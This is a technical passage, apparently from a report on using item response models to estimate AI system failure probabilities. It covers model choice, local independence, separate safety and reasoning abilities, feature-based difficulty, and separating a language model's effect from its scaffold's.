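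Their results favor the 2PL over the Rasch model, though less clearly than the headline result suggests. A likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether chance could explain the larger model's better fit, rejected equal discriminations on all eight benchmarks. AIC, a score that rewards fit and penalizes each extra parameter, also favored the 2PL on all eight. BIC, which penalizes parameters more heavily, favored the Rasch model on seven of the eight. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty and point out that the fitted discriminations vary about tenfold within every benchmark. Some of that variation must be noise, since each item has only about 170 responses, but it is unlikely to be all noise.

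The 3PL improved AIC only on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, perhaps because lenient grading lets some weak responses pass. The 4PL did not improve AIC on any benchmark, and on several it fitted worse than the 3PL. The 4PL with d set to 1 is the 3PL, so its best fit cannot be worse. The software had therefore failed to find the best fit when estimating up to 5,000 parameters from about 170 systems. This failure is a good reason not to use the 4PL on such data, but it makes the 4PL's results weak evidence that the items have no ceiling.

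Zhou and colleagues chose the four-parameter logistic model (4PL). They used neural networks to estimate the parameters of 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, based on the answers of 12 language models. Their 4PL correctly predicted 80.0% of the answers they had held back for testing, compared with 79.5% for the one-parameter version. They found no consistent benefit from extra parameters when they used conventional estimation methods.

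Zhou and colleagues' estimates of the upper asymptote, which they call feasibility, look more dramatic. They average 0.95 for ARC-C, a set of school science questions, but 0.64 for GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and 0.50 for TheoremQA, which tests the application of theorems. They read the low values as a sign of flawed questions. However, an average of 0.64 would mean that no system, however able, could expect to score more than 64% on GPQA Diamond, and later systems have scored far above that. With only 12 systems, a hard question that most of them fail can look impossible.

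*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* found that the 3PL was better than the 2PL on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a system repeats common misconceptions, but that the results were mixed on four other benchmarks. The 2PL is a sensible default for estimating ordinary success rates, but these comparisons provide very little evidence about ceilings of 99% or 99.9%, which a risk analyst would worry about.

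### Local independence

All four models assume local independence. For a system with ability θ, let Y₁ to Yₘ be its outcomes on m items. The assumption is that their joint probability, given the ability and the item parameters, is the product of the separate probabilities:

P(Y₁, Y₂, …, Yₘ | θ) = P(Y₁ | θ) × P(Y₂ | θ) × … × P(Yₘ | θ)

Once a system's ability is known, its failure on one item gives no further information about its results on the others. Outcomes can still be correlated across systems. Suppose 100 strong systems have an ability of 2.2, 100 weak ones have an ability of −2.2, and two items both have a difficulty of 0. Under the Rasch model, each strong system has a 90% probability of succeeding on each item, and each weak system has a 10% probability.

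| Systems | Pass both | Pass only item 1 | Pass only item 2 | Fail both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 strong | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 100 weak | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| All 200 | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

Among the strong systems, 90% pass item 2 whether or not they passed item 1, and 10% of the weak systems do, so the items are independent within each group. Among all 200 systems, 82% of those that pass item 1 also pass item 2, compared with 18% of those that fail it, and the correlation between the items is 0.64. All of this correlation comes from mixing strong and weak systems.

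This means that failures on the two items are independent only once the system's ability is known. If a company buys one of these 200 systems at random, it has a 50% chance of failing each item but a 41% chance of failing both, not the 25% that multiplying would give.

Shared context breaks the assumption that responses are independent once ability and difficulty are fixed. Stanford AIMS Lab lists items about the same reading passage and items that use the same prompt template as examples. Suppose a system answers two questions about one contract and fails each with a probability of 10%. If the failures are independent, it fails both 1% of the time. If every failure comes from misreading the contract, it fails both 10% of the time, although its ability and the difficulty of each question are the same. In a task with many steps, an early mistake can also cause later ones. Ignoring these links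 leads a model to underestimate the chance of several failures at once. It also means counting ten questions about one contract as ten separate pieces of evidence, which makes the ability estimate seem more certain than it is.

To detect the problem, researchers subtract the predicted success probability from each outcome and check whether the remainders are correlated between items. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Cartography* with data on more than 4,000 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They found correlated remainders under every structure of abilities they tried.

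They also describe a dependence between systems. Many leaderboard entries are modified copies or mergers of a few base models, so 4,000 rows contain much less information than rows from 4,000 unrelated systems would. This problem is separate from violations of local independence, which concern the items, but it also makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

### Is there a single ability?

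The models so far represent each system with one ability. This is a strong assumption because it means one number per system is enough to explain all the correlations between items. If some items also depend on a second ability, they stay correlated after the model accounts for the first.

On benchmarks of general capability, the claim is roughly right. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for five benchmarks, but from only 19 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier analyses that used more than one factor. A 2023 analysis of 29 models used three and still fitted poorly by the usual standards, and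 a 2024 study settled on a general factor plus a second one for language and specialist knowledge.

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one factor dominates because all these systems began by learning to predict internet text. The choice of systems probably matters too. If the data include both tiny and very large models, the large ones will do better at nearly everything, and this alone produces a strong general factor. An analyst choosing between two leading systems can't assume that they differ along only one dimension.

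Benchmark averages can also hide differences that appear at the item level. Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures on items from six benchmarks. They scored each structure's predictions by the chance of ranking a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. On held-out responses, a structure with one general ability scored 0.90, and one that added a separate ability for each benchmark scored 0.95.

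Safety benchmarks fit a single ability much less well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first estimated a separate ability for each of their eight benchmarks and then applied factor analysis to the 134 language models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They chose three:

- Refusal strictness covers HarmBench and two similar benchmarks of harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a system answers harmless requests that look harmful, lies at the opposite end.
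- Truthfulness covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, another set of requests that a system should refuse. It is almost unrelated to refusal strictness.
- Contextual harm covers AdvBench, which contains harmful requests, and a benchmark on health questions.

The second group is odd, since Do-Not-Answer is supposed to test refusal, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their names for the factors only summarize a statistical pattern. The number of factors is also uncertain. When they fitted all the items at once, adding a second ability greatly improved predictions for held-out models, adding a third improved them further by less than half as much, and the model with two abilities had the best BIC. They conclude that there are at least two abilities and that they cannot tell from the data whether there is a third.

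Even one safety benchmark can mix several abilities. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined how 81 language models responded to 398 HarmBench items of three types: direct harmful requests, requests with a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. They compared item response models that have a single ability with ones that have a separate ability for each type. The table shows the log-loss of these item response models on held-out responses, which is lower when a model gives the actual responses a higher probability.

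| Item parameters | One ability | Three abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 0.330 | 0.263 |
| 2PL | 0.470 | 0.258 |
| 3PL | 0.322 | 0.261 |

The 2PL with one ability does so badly that something probably went wrong in the fitting. It includes the Rasch model as a special case, yet the reported AIC values imply that it fitted even the training data much worse. The fair comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258, where the typical probability given to the actual outcome rises from about 72% to 77%. For these data, the number of abilities matters more than the choice between Rasch, 2PL and 3PL, and with three abilities that choice hardly matters.

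Much of the gain from adding a second ability comes from the copyright items. As Stewart and colleagues point out, whether a system reproduces a song lyric depends largely on whether it memorized it, and much less on whether it tends to refuse. Without these items, a second ability still helped in all five of their tests, but it reduced the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, reaches a similar result with a broader set of benchmarks. Ai2 fitted a model with several abilities to the answers of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was meant to measure. Two main abilities emerged, which Ai2 identifies as safety and general reasoning. Most benchmarks tracked the ability they were meant to measure, and HarmBench tracked safety except on its copyright questions.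 BBQ, a test of social bias usually classed as a safety benchmark, had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and almost none with safety. A system can fail a BBQ question because it confuses the people in the story rather than because it relies on a stereotype.

BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a method that expects a system to do equally well on every question in a benchmark. The comparison shows that modeling individual items helps, but not that the second ability does, because the simpler method has no item difficulties. Ai2 notes that a different set of benchmarks could produce different abilities. Its set did not include TruthfulQA, for example, which may be why no truthfulness factor appeared. All 100 language models date from March 2025 or earlier.

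### What this means for a single difficulty number

A model with two abilities replaces the single difference θ − b with a weighted sum:

logit of P(success) = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − k

Here a₁ and a₂ measure how much the item depends on each ability, and k is higher for items that are harder overall. No single order of difficulty now holds for every system. Suppose one set of tasks depends only on calculation and another only on reading long documents, each with a weight of 1 on the ability it depends on and k equal to 0. System A has an ability of 2 in calculation and 0 in reading, and system B has the reverse.

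| System | Failure rate on calculation tasks | Failure rate on reading tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 12% |

If the benchmark has the same number of tasks of each kind, both systems fail 31% of the time. A Rasch model fitted to these two systems gives them the same ability and all the tasks the same difficulty, so it predicts a 31% failure rate on every task. That is correct on average, but a company that uses system A only to read contracts will see it fail 50% of the time. A single difficulty number is therefore safe only if the deployment draws on the abilities in about the same proportions as the benchmark, or if the systems have similar profiles. Otherwise the analyst needs a separate scale for each kind of task.

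With safety failures, the abilities can also conflict. A stricter system refuses more requests, both harmful and harmless, so it fails fewer HarmBench items and more OR-Bench-Hard items. If "failure" covers both answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, averaging the two hides this trade-off. The analyst has to decide which mistake the risk analysis is about before estimating any difficulty.

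A single scale can also misrepresent a particular developer's systems. Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall refusal scores and found 13 HarmBench items on which one developer's models still did clearly better. When they matched the models separately on each of the three request types, only one such item remained. They caution that the separate scores may have absorbed real differences between the developers. In either case, a difficulty estimated from many developers' systems may be wrong for the system a company plans to use, so the analyst should check it against that system's results on similar tasks.

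## Conditions as shifts in difficulty

The four standard models estimate how difficult each item is but do not explain why. Explanatory item response models link difficulty to recorded features of the item, such as a long input or a missing tool. Each feature's effect, measured in logits, replaces a condition factor. Whether this avoids double counting depends less on the formula than on which items researchers ran under which conditions.

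### The linear logistic test model

In 1973 Gerhard Fischer published the linear logistic test model. It keeps the Rasch formula but replaces the separate difficulty of every item with a sum:

b = c + η₁x₁ + η₂x₂ + … + ηₖxₖ

Each x records how much of a feature the item has, often 1 for present and 0 for absent. Each η is the effect of that feature on difficulty, in logits, and c is the difficulty of an item with none of the features. Suppose c is −1, a long input adds 0.5 and a missing tool adds 1.5. An item with neither feature has a difficulty of −1, and an item with both has a difficulty of 1. A system with an ability of 2 fails the first item 4.7% of the time and the second 27% of the time.

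For 1,000 items with six features, the Rasch model needs 1,000 difficulty parameters, while Fischer's model needs seven parameters in total. Fischer's model can also estimate the difficulty of a task that nobody has run, as long as an analyst can list the task's features. The Rasch model can't do this, because it estimates an item's difficulty only from responses to that item.

*Bayesian item response models for citizen science ecological data* (2020) applies the method outside education, to volunteers who identify animals in photographs. The difficulty of a photograph is the sum of effects for features such as the species and the camera site. Researchers learn which sites produce hard photographs, but not how hard any particular photograph is.

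In *The Computational Assessment Stack*, von Davier (2026) traces this approach from Fischer to the general framework Paul De Boeck and Mark Wilson published in 2004. In these explanatory models, recorded features can explain item difficulty, respondent ability, or both.

### Why each item needs a remainder

Fischer's original model assumes that two items with the same features are equally difficult. This is rarely true. Two questions about a 300-page contract both have a long input, but one might ask for the date on the first page and the other for the combined effect of three clauses. Later versions therefore add a remainder ε for each item:

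b = c + η₁x₁ + η₂x₂ + … + ηₖxₖ + ε

Researchers usually assume that the remainders follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The remainders can be large even when researchers choose the features carefully. *Bayes Nets in Educational Assessment* (2013) cites a 1991 study by Scheuneman, Gerritz and Embretson of the reading section of a US examination for teachers, in which features such as sentence complexity and the knowledge a question required explained about 65% of the variance in difficulty.

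The other 35% of the variance can change a failure probability substantially. If the difficulties on such a test had a standard deviation of 1.7 logits, the part that the features don't explain would have a standard deviation of about 1 logit. A system that fails a typical item with certain features 10% of the time would fail an item with the same features 4% of the time if it were one logit easier, and 23% of the time if it were one logit harder. An analyst who knows only the features of a new task should therefore give a range of failure probabilities.

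Leaving out the remainder also makes condition effects look too certain. Suppose 20 systems each attempt one item with a long input and one with a short input, and 12 fail the long one while 4 fail the short one. Without a remainder, the model treats all 40 outcomes as evidence about input length, even though they come from only two items, which may differ in many other ways. Including a remainder makes the estimated effect of length very uncertain.

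### Effects on difficulty, on ability, and on particular items

With conditions included, the model for one system and one item becomes:

logit of P(failure) = b + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ − θ

Here b is the item's difficulty when no bad condition is present, and each δ is the effect of one condition. In this form, a condition makes an item harder by the same amount for every system. A badly scanned page might work this way if all systems receive the same scan.

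Other conditions belong to the system. If a company limits one system to short answers, this lowers that system's ability on every item and leaves other systems unaffected. Losing one unit of ability has the same effect on the limited system's results as making every item one unit harder, so an analyst cannot tell from that system's results alone which happened. The distinction matters when the analyst applies the estimate to another system, especially for scaffolds, the programs that supply a model's tools and prompts.

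A condition can also affect some items or systems more than others, which statisticians call an interaction. Suppose a system with a calculator fails 5% of arithmetic tasks and 5% of other tasks, and is given equal numbers of each. Removing the calculator adds 3 logits to the difficulty of the arithmetic tasks, which raises their failure rate to 51%, but doesn't affect the other tasks. The average failure rate is then 28%. A model with a single shift for all tasks would predict about 28% for both kinds, which is far too low for the arithmetic tasks and far too high for the others.

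SPAR-H accounts for one such interaction in how it defines available time. Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to judge available time relative to the time the task requires, so ten minutes can be ample for one task and inadequate for another. "Long input" probably needs similar treatment for AI systems. A 300-page document is a much smaller obstacle when the answer is in the table of contents than when it depends on passages scattered throughout.

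Two conditions can also interact. A long input may do little harm when the system has a search tool, and losing the tool may do little harm on short inputs, but the two together could do severe harm. The model can include this interaction as an extra term, δ₁₂x₁x₂, which applies only when both conditions are present. Eight conditions form 28 such pairs, so an analyst has to choose which ones to estimate.

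### Adding logits multiplies odds

In this model, as in the Rasch model, effects multiply the odds, so a condition that adds δ to the logit of failure multiplies the odds of failure by e^δ. In the table, each of two conditions adds 1 logit and so multiplies the odds by 2.72. The last row takes the factor by which one condition raises the failure probability and applies it twice.

| Conditions present | Easy task | Hard task |
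|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 27% |
| One | 4.7% | 50% |
| Both | 11.9% | 73% |
| Both, according to the product rule | 12.5% | 93% |

The two methods give nearly the same result for the easy task, so an analyst who works only with small probabilities gains little from the logit scale. For the hard task, the product rule overestimates the failure probability by 20 percentage points, even though the conditions do not overlap and are not confounded.

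The same shift also corresponds to a different condition factor for each base rate. If a condition multiplies the odds by R and the base failure probability is p, the probability rises by this factor:

condition factor = R / (1 + p × (R − 1))

With R = 2.72, the factor is 2.64 at a base rate of 1.8%, 1.86 at 27%, and 1.46 at 50%. If the effect is constant in logits, a condition factor measured on easy tasks is therefore too large for hard ones.

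Whether a condition shifts difficulty by a constant number of logits is an empirical question. Suppose two conditions each double the failure probability whatever the base rate, taking it from 20% to 40% and then to 80%. The first increase is 0.98 logits and the second is 1.79, so a logit model needs an interaction term to fit them.

### The SPAR-H adjustment multiplies odds

The SPAR-H adjustment formula follows from the same rule. Let N be the base error probability, C the product of the condition factors, and HEP the resulting human error probability. Multiplying the base odds, N/(1 − N), by C and converting the result back to a probability gives the formula:

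HEP = [N × C / (1 − N)] / [1 + N × C / (1 − N)] = N × C / (N × (C − 1) + 1)

The adjustment adds ln C to the logit of N, so it rests on the same assumption as an item response model in which every condition shifts difficulty by a constant amount.

Because SPAR-H switches to this formula only at the third bad condition, adding that condition can lower the calculated error probability. A crew with little training and a poor interface has two condition factors of 10 for diagnosis, so the ordinary product rule gives an error probability of 0.01 × 100 = 1.0. If the crew is also under high stress, C rises to 200 but the adjusted probability is 0.67, as if the stress made the crew more reliable. Multiplying odds in both cases would give 0.50 without the stress and 0.67 with it.

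The formula keeps the result below 1, but it can't remove confounding. C is the product of the analyst's existing factors, so if those are inflated, C is too. That is why the adjusted prediction for the confounded example was still twice the true rate. Unlike the SPAR-H adjustment, a latent difficulty model can estimate the effects by comparing outcomes on the same item, or on items whose difficulty is known from other runs, but only if the data contain such comparisons.

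### When one condition per item is not enough

Suppose a benchmark contains each item in only one version, so some items always have a long input and the others never do. For an item with a long input, the data depend only on b + δ, the sum of the item's difficulty and the shift for long inputs. An analyst could raise δ by 1, lower b by 1 for every long-input item, and get the same predictions. Testing more systems or adding more runs would not separate b from δ, because it would only make the estimate of their sum more precise.

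If each item runs under only one condition, an analyst cannot separate the effects of the conditions from the difficulty of the items without further assumptions. Likewise, if each system runs under only one condition, the analyst needs further assumptions to separate those effects from the systems' abilities.

Analysts usually also assume that the remainders average zero under every condition, which means that items with long inputs would be no harder on average than the rest if their inputs were short. Hidden difficulty violates this assumption. In the earlier example, where neither condition had any effect, tasks with one condition are on average 1.34 logits harder than tasks with neither, and tasks with both are 2.69 logits harder. Fitting the model would give an estimated effect of about 1.34 logits for each condition, which multiplies the odds of failure by 3.8. These estimates would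 fit the averages almost perfectly even though both true effects are zero.

Such a model would still predict failures well on the tasks it was fitted to, because its estimate of each task's total difficulty is right. The error appears when a developer supplies the missing tool and expects the failure rate to fall. It also appears if an analyst adds the effect of a missing tool to a difficulty estimated from runs without the tool. That difficulty already includes any such effect, so the analyst counts it twice on the logit scale.

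Researchers can justify the assumption by assigning items to conditions at random, but the estimate may remain imprecise. If the remainders have a standard deviation of 1 logit and each condition has 50 items, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of 0.2 logits, however many times each system attempts each item. The 95% interval for the effect on the odds then runs from about a third below the estimate to about half above it.

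### A small crossed design

A crossed design is better. The table shows one system's failure rates on two tasks, each with four versions. The researchers lengthen the input by adding irrelevant pages and remove the tool by switching it off.

| Task | Neither condition | Long input | Missing tool | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 73% | 73% |

An ordinary benchmark might contain only the first version of task 1 and the last version of task 2. Their failure rates, 4.7% and 73%, differ by 4 logits, and the analyst could not tell how much of that difference comes from the task, the long input or the missing tool. The full table shows that task 2 is 3 logits harder than task 1, that the missing tool adds 1 logit, and that the long input adds nothing. The analyst can also use the table to check for interactions, and here the missing tool adds the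 same amount for both tasks and both input lengths.

The difficulty of the items cancels out in such a design. Suppose a system attempts each task once with a tool and once without it. Let o be the odds of failure on a task with the tool, and o × e^δ the odds without it. If the two attempts are independent given the task, the chance of failing only without the tool, divided by the chance of failing only with it, is:

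[o × e^δ / (1 + o × e^δ)] × [1 / (1 + o)] ÷ ([1 / (1 + o × e^δ)] × [o / (1 + o)]) = e^δ

The odds o cancel, so this ratio is the same for easy and hard tasks. If a system attempts 200 tasks once with the tool and once without it, and fails 30 only without the tool and 10 only with it, we estimate that a missing tool multiplies the odds of failure by 3. The other 160 tasks, which had the same result both times, provide no information about the effect. With only 40 informative tasks, the 95% interval for the multiplier is about 1.5 to 6.

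Researchers can run just two of the four versions of each item, rotating the pairs so that some pairs differ only in input length and others only in the tool. Repeating this with several systems shows whether the effects differ between them.

Crossing also has limits. Adding irrelevant pages makes an input longer, but this doesn't measure the effect of the additional exceptions and cross-references that a naturally long contract may have. Some conditions are part of the task itself, so replacing an obscure tax rule with a familiar one, for example, produces a different question.

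### Rated demands: ADeLe

Without a crossed design, researchers can try to record enough about each item to account for its difficulty. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, did this for 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. They call the result ADeLe (annotated demand levels) and say that the linear logistic test model in particular inspired it.

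They wrote 18 rubrics, each rating one kind of demand an item makes, from 0 for none to 5 or more. Eleven cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need for the task, and atypicality, which measures how unlikely it is that the item has appeared elsewhere. Another scale measures how hard the answer is to guess. GPT-4o applied the rubrics, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five human raters on a sample of items.

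The demands help explain results that are puzzling from an average score alone. One small reasoning model scored 59% on GPQA, a set of science questions, and 62% on the easier half of OlymMATH, a mathematics benchmark. GPQA demands less reasoning but also requires knowledge of the natural and applied sciences. The same model scored 13% on the harder half of OlymMATH, which demands more reasoning but is otherwise similar to the easier half.

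Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained a separate random forest, which combines many decision trees, for each of 15 language models. Each forest used an item's 19 ratings to predict the probability that the language model would succeed on it. They tested these predictions on held-out items, then on entire tasks and finally on entire benchmarks that were absent from training. AUROC is the chance of ranking a random success above a random failure, and the calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed success rates.

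| Test items | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones. Rated demands therefore seem to carry over to unfamiliar tasks better than patterns in the wording do. The result for new benchmarks is the most relevant to a company with its own kind of work. A calibration error of 4 percentage points is too large for estimating a failure probability of 1%.

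The random forest can represent any interaction between demands, so it is not an additive model. The preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), also reports results for a logistic regression, which adds the effects of the 19 ratings in logits and is the closest test of the additive model. Its AUROC was 0.80 on familiar tasks, 0.78 on new tasks and 0.71 on new benchmarks, so simple addition retains most of the predictive power on average. But for o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, the regression's AUROC on new benchmarks was only 0.61, not far above guessing. The gap between the two methods could come from interactions or from demands whose effect is not proportional to their rating, and this comparison cannot separate the two.

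The preprint also contains indirect evidence about double counting. Volume, atypicality and guessability resemble condition factors because they make an item harder or easier without changing the capability it requires. A random forest given only these three ratings had an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks, but removing them from the full set of 19 lowered the AUROC only from 0.84 to 0.83. Most of what they predict can therefore be predicted from the other demands. An analyst who estimated factors for volume and atypicality alone, then applied them to a base rate already adjusted for difficulty, would probably count much of that difficulty twice.

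ADeLe differs from an explanatory item response model in two ways. It fits each language model separately, so adding new systems does not change the results for old ones. It also has no item-specific remainder, so two items with identical ratings get the same predicted probability.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues say their profiles explain what causes failure. The predictions do not show that the demands are the cause, because each item appears in only one version, and a demand may predict failure only because it accompanies something the rubrics miss. The data are also less informative about current systems, because the strongest model they tested, o1 from December 2024, succeeded on 84% of the items, and very few items had a demand of 5 or more.

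### Prompt length in mathematics problems

*Too long; didn't solve* (Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy, 2026) examined one condition, prompt length. Experts wrote 607 original mathematics problems and kept only those that caused failures in strong language models. Five other models then attempted each problem five times, with average failure rates ranging from 42% for GPT 5 to 86% for GPT 4.1.

For each model and problem, the researchers calculated the fraction of the five attempts that failed and fitted this equation:

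failure fraction = β₀ + β₁L + u + vL + ε

L is the logarithm of one plus the number of words in the problem. The terms u and v let each language model have its own failure rate and sensitivity to length. The estimate of β₁ is 0.118, with a standard error of 0.037, so doubling the length of a problem goes with a failure rate about 8 percentage points higher.

The variance of v, which measures how much sensitivity differs between models, is 0.006. Cabrera and colleagues describe this variation as very small, but the standard deviation is 0.077, about two-thirds of the average effect, so one model could easily be three or four times as sensitive to length as another. Five models are too few to show how much sensitivity really varies, but the estimate does not support using the same length effect for every system.

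The equation also adds percentage points instead of logits. With the average effect, doubling a typical prompt twice would raise GPT 4.1's predicted failure rate from 86% to 102%. The choice of scale matters even more for an analyst applying the finding to easier tasks. Near the average failure rate of 67%, adding 8 points multiplies the odds of failure by roughly 1.45. For a task with a base failure rate of 2%, adding 8 points gives 10%, while multiplying the odds by 1.45 gives 2.9%.

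It is also unclear whether length causes the failures. Each problem has only one length, so by the identification rule the effect of length cannot be separated from the problem's difficulty. One sign that difficulty plays a large part is that the length of the experts' written solutions predicted failure slightly better than the length of the prompts did, with rank correlations of 0.32 and 0.28. The language models never saw these solutions, so the length of the solutions cannot have caused the failures. Longer solutions presumably go with problems that need more reasoning, and longer prompts may too.

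The researchers fitted prompt length and solution length in separate equations. An analyst who converted both estimates into condition factors and multiplied them would double-count any difficulty they share. The selection of problems may have had the opposite effect, making length look less harmful than it is, because a short problem had to be hard for some other reason for the strong models used in screening to fail to solve it.

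Cabrera and colleagues present their results as descriptive and recommend that future studies estimate an effect for each problem as well as each model. Problem effects would add the missing remainder and give a more accurate standard error, since the present equation treats five models' results on one problem as unrelated after accounting for length. They would not separate length from difficulty while each problem has only one length, but testing versions of the same problem at different lengths, which the paper also suggests, would.

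## Separating the model from its scaffold: the evidence

An AI agent that fixes software bugs consists of a language model and a scaffold that supplies its tools and prompts. Public leaderboards list hundreds of these model-scaffold combinations, often with results for each task, so the scaffold is probably the best-studied condition in AI testing. If a scaffold shifts ability by the same number of logits for every language model, an analyst can estimate the shift from one group of systems and apply it to another. Most of the evidence comes from coding benchmarks, where teams choose which model to pair with which scaffold.

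### Ability as a sum of two parts

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, replaced the single ability in the Rasch model with a sum:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θₘ + θₛ − b)))

Here θₘ is the ability of the language model and θₛ is the contribution of the scaffold. Leaderboards rarely share the same combinations of model and scaffold, but they often share language models or scaffolds, so researchers can use the sum to put several benchmarks on one scale. Ge and colleagues used four coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real issues from Python projects, and SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks of the same type. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks in a computer terminal, and GSO tests whether agents can make programs run faster.

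To see whether the sum could predict a new combination of language model and scaffold, they divided the agents into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. They scored only agents whose language model and scaffold both appeared in the training data, but not together. On SWE-bench Pro and GSO, every language model runs in the same scaffold, so this test was possible only on the other two benchmarks. The table shows how well each method ranked successes above failures (AUROC).

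| Prediction | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Each task's average success rate | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Language model plus scaffold | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Rasch model that has seen the held-out results | 0.949 | 0.935 |

Ge and colleagues conclude that the abilities of the language model and the scaffold add together "without pairwise interaction terms". Their results show that the sum predicts well, but they are weak evidence that it is the right formula. In a separate test on held-out responses from SWE-bench Verified, the sum had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.937 for taking the larger of the two abilities and 0.933 for multiplying them. A version that gave each language model its own sensitivity to scaffolds, which is an interaction, tied with the sum. Much of this score comes from telling easy tasks from hard ones, which all these formulas can do. The multiplication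 combined the two abilities on the logit scale, so it did not test the product rule for failure probabilities.

The estimates of separate scaffold abilities are less reliable than the predictions. Across the four benchmarks, 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once. Ge and colleagues note that the estimated ability of such a scaffold tends to reflect the strength of the one language model it was paired with. They also warn that adding model and scaffold abilities may stop working as developers train language models for particular scaffolds.

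New combinations are much easier to predict than new benchmarks. Ge and colleagues also had language models rate each task on 15 features, such as the complexity of the solution, and estimated its difficulty from the ratings. For new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, these estimates gave an AUROC of 0.840. When they held out all of SWE-bench Pro, the AUROC was 0.696, compared with 0.913 for a model fitted with the benchmark's results.

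### The connected core

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, added a third term for whatever the language model and the scaffold leave unexplained:

ability = μ (language model) + γ (scaffold) + δ (pair)

Setting every δ to zero gives the sum that Ge and colleagues used. Bulut assumes that each term is normally distributed and estimates its variance, which shows how much of the spread in ability comes from each source.

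The main data are 83,000 task results from 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, submitted between October 2023 and September 2026. Across all the runs, language models account for 53% of the variance in ability, scaffolds for 38%, and particular combinations of the two for 9%. But 93 of the 111 language models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds appear with only one language model. When a language model and a scaffold appear only with each other, the data determine only the sum of their effects, just as a benchmark with one version of each item cannot separate the effect of a condition from the item's difficulty. The split between the two then depends largely on the assumed normal distributions.

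Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the connected core, the part of the data where language models and scaffolds cross. Finding this core means removing every run whose language model appears in only one scaffold, or whose scaffold appears with only one language model, and repeating until no such runs remain. For example, if a language model ran in scaffolds A and B, and B ran nothing else, removing B leaves the language model with only A, so its runs in A are removed too. On SWE-bench Verified, this leaves only 35 runs, with 10 language models and 10 scaffolds.

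Terminal-Bench 2.0 has a better design for separating the model from its scaffold. Bulut used 143 runs with 62,682 attempts, usually five per task in each run. The benchmark's developers ran many language models in a reference scaffold called Terminus 2, and more than half of the models appear in at least two scaffolds.

| Data | Runs | Language model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
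| SWE-bench Verified, connected core | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, connected core | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The scaffold's share of variance on SWE-bench Verified falls from 38% in the full data to 14% in the core, mainly because the language models in the core differ more from each other. In squared logits, the variance between language models rises from 1.66 to 5.11, while the variance between scaffolds falls only from 1.19 to 0.85. A scaffold one standard deviation better than average still multiplies the odds of success by about 2.5 in the core, compared with 3.0 in the full data. An analyst needs these multipliers because a share of variance depends on which language models happen to be in the data.

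The estimate for the core is also very uncertain. The 95% interval for the scaffold's share runs from 2% to 39%, which includes the 38% from the full data. Once the statistical model includes a term for each pair, the general effect of scaffolds is not statistically significant (p = 0.11). On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the evidence for a general effect is clear, but the effect is smaller. A scaffold one standard deviation better than average multiplies the odds of success there by about 1.6.

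### Does the same scaffold help every model?

Bulut's tests reject strict additivity on both benchmarks. The pair term has a standard deviation of 0.56 logits in the core of SWE-bench Verified and 0.31 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Bulut calls this departure small, and it is small compared with the differences between language models, but it can still matter in a risk analysis. A pair that is 0.56 logits worse than additivity predicts has 1.75 times the predicted odds of failure, which raises a failure probability of 5% to 8.4%.

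Language model effects carry over well between scaffolds. Bulut refitted the Terminal-Bench data without any Terminus 2 runs and compared the estimated effect of each language model with its ability in Terminus 2. The correlation was 0.95 across the 25 language models that had both measures. Ge and colleagues had reported 0.974 for a similar comparison, but their estimates included the Terminus 2 runs, so some agreement was guaranteed.

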